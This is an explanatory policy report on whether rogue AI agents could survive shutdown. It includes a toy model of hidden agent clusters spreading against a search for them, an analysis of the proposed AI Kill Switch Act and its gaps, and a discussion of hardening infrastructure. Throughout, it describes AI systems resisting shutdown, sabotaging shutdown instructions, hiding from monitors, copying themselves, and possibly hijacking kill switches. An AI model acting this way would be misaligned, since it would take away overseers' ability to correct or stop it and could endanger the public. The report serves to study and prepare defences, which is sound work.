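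Whether rogue agents could survive shutdown attempts before they could cause a catastrophe depends partly on what a catastrophe requires. If it requires a huge number of agents, as a takeover presumably would, a small group could survive well before it became dangerous. But an agent with expert-level security skills might be able to do great damage without making more copies of itself. If skill is enough, the agents in METR's analysis would gain both abilities at about the same time.

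Whether a rogue AI survives also depends on how hard the authorities try to shut it down. They might pay little attention to a few agents that did no serious harm, much as some internet providers may have tolerated the Conficker worm once it was under control. Surviving years of neglect is weak evidence that agents could survive a determined search. METR found in 2026 that agents could not defend a sizeable rogue deployment, but it studied agents inside AI companies, so the finding does not settle whether agents elsewhere could resist shutdown.

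In forum discussions of METR's analysis, sceptics argued that agents become easier to detect as they do more, because each theft, purchase or attack gives investigators something to trace. Others replied that the authorities would have to find and remove every copy, not just most of them.

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that each month the authorities find and shut down a share *f* of the hidden clusters, and that each remaining cluster then sets up *g* new ones on average. The number of clusters is multiplied each month by

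(1 − *f*) × (1 + *g*).

The agents spread if this is greater than 1 and dwindle if it is less. With invented numbers and 100 clusters at the start, the average results are:

| Agents and search | Found each month (*f*) | New clusters per survivor (*g*) | Clusters after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet agents, hard to find | 10% | 0.11 | 99 |
| Fast-growing agents, weak search | 40% | 1 | 299 |
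| Fast-growing agents, strong search | 60% | 1 | 26 |

The quiet agents survive but don't grow, which is the possibility METR described of agents surviving without reaching a dangerous scale. If the sceptics are right that agents cannot increase *g* very much without also increasing *f*, trying to grow quickly would put them in the last row. The sceptics' opponents are right that the clean-up would still take a long time, since even with the strong search, the average number of clusters would not fall below one until the 21st month.

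The last few copies matter less if a catastrophe takes thousands of clusters, because the authorities then only have to keep the number of clusters below that. But if one skilled agent is enough, leaving a single copy could be as dangerous as leaving a hundred.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act could reach

US law may soon let the government order AI shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

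After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. Defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown order would not destroy the model.

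The bill treats harm and resistance to shutdown as separate reasons for an order. Unintended behaviour by an AI system counts as an incident if it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, even if the system stops as soon as someone tells it to. Sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction also counts, even if nobody gets hurt. Hiding from a monitoring system and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended count too.

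The government can issue an order only after an incident, so the order would come too late to stop a harm that takes an hour. The bill might still help in that case, because the company could use its required shutdown capability without waiting for an order.

The bill covers a company only if it offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power. These conditions fit the largest commercial AI services, which run on computers that the company owns or rents. They exclude small firms, purely academic or personal projects, and almost certainly narrow tools like the program that designed 40,000 toxic molecules. The bill also appears to exclude models that a company keeps entirely to itself.

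Even when the bill covers a company, an order can only make the company stop what it controls. If someone has stolen a model's weights or downloaded published ones, the developer cannot switch off that person's copy. The bill might cover a firm that sells access to a published model, if the firm earned enough, but it would not cover someone running the model at home. It also seems not to cover a cloud provider that unknowingly rented machines to a rogue AI. In practice, the government might be unable to shut down copies on foreign machines. In an August interview on CNBC, Lieu said that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private, so an order could reach those models most easily.

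The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that an incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the poor fit. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the department could widen them, but it wouldn't require updates to the definition of an incident.

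In RAND's scenario, the 26 deaths in Los Angeles would pass the bill's threshold of 10, but during the first week nobody could have told the department which company should receive the order.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Republican Representative Brett Guthrie also supports requiring kill switches. If the bill fails, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and Lieu will hold his party's fourth-highest post in the House.

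FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Republican senator John Kennedy, who wants companies rather than the government to control a kill switch. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates calls a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. The July incidents support Gates, because OpenAI took far longer to notice that something was wrong than to begin stopping its agents, and a kill switch can shorten *S* but not *D*.

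### How preparation moves the threshold

An AI that could resist shutdown this year might be unable to next year, even if it had improved, because officials had listed what to unplug and rehearsed doing it. RAND's participants wanted shutdown switches and manual backups for robots, vehicles and infrastructure, reserve systems for finance, food and health care, and secure communications. They also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unknown AI agent, and a back channel to China that officials had used before the crisis.

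Preparation can also create new weaknesses. Some of Smith and colleagues' participants worried about the security of shutdown switches in large numbers of networked products. An AI that gained control of the switches could use them to turn off the water supply. Physical switches that no program can operate, which some participants suggested, may therefore be safer. Vermeer sees a similar problem with digital vermin, since a rogue AI might find their kill switch and use it against them.

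Another approach is to make infrastructure harder for a rogue AI to damage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND proposal to protect infrastructure so well that even a superintelligence could not successfully attack it. The post argues that if this worked, it would also protect against people who used AI as a weapon, and that even models with published weights would no longer threaten human existence. It is very uncertain whether such strong protection is possible, but partial protection would still help against weaker systems.

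Hardening and better shutdown plans would both make people safer, but hardening makes the claim more likely to hold and better plans make it less likely. In the earlier example with invented scores, killing thousands of people required a weapons score of 60, and surviving a company's all-out shutdown effort required an evasion score of 75. One system scored 65 on both skills and another scored 80 on both. Suppose hardening raised the required weapons score to 70. The weaker system could no longer kill thousands, and the stronger one could still do so but could also resist the company, so the claim would hold for both. Suppose instead that better plans raised the required evasion score to 85. Both systems could still kill thousands, but the company could shut down either of them, so the claim would be false for both.
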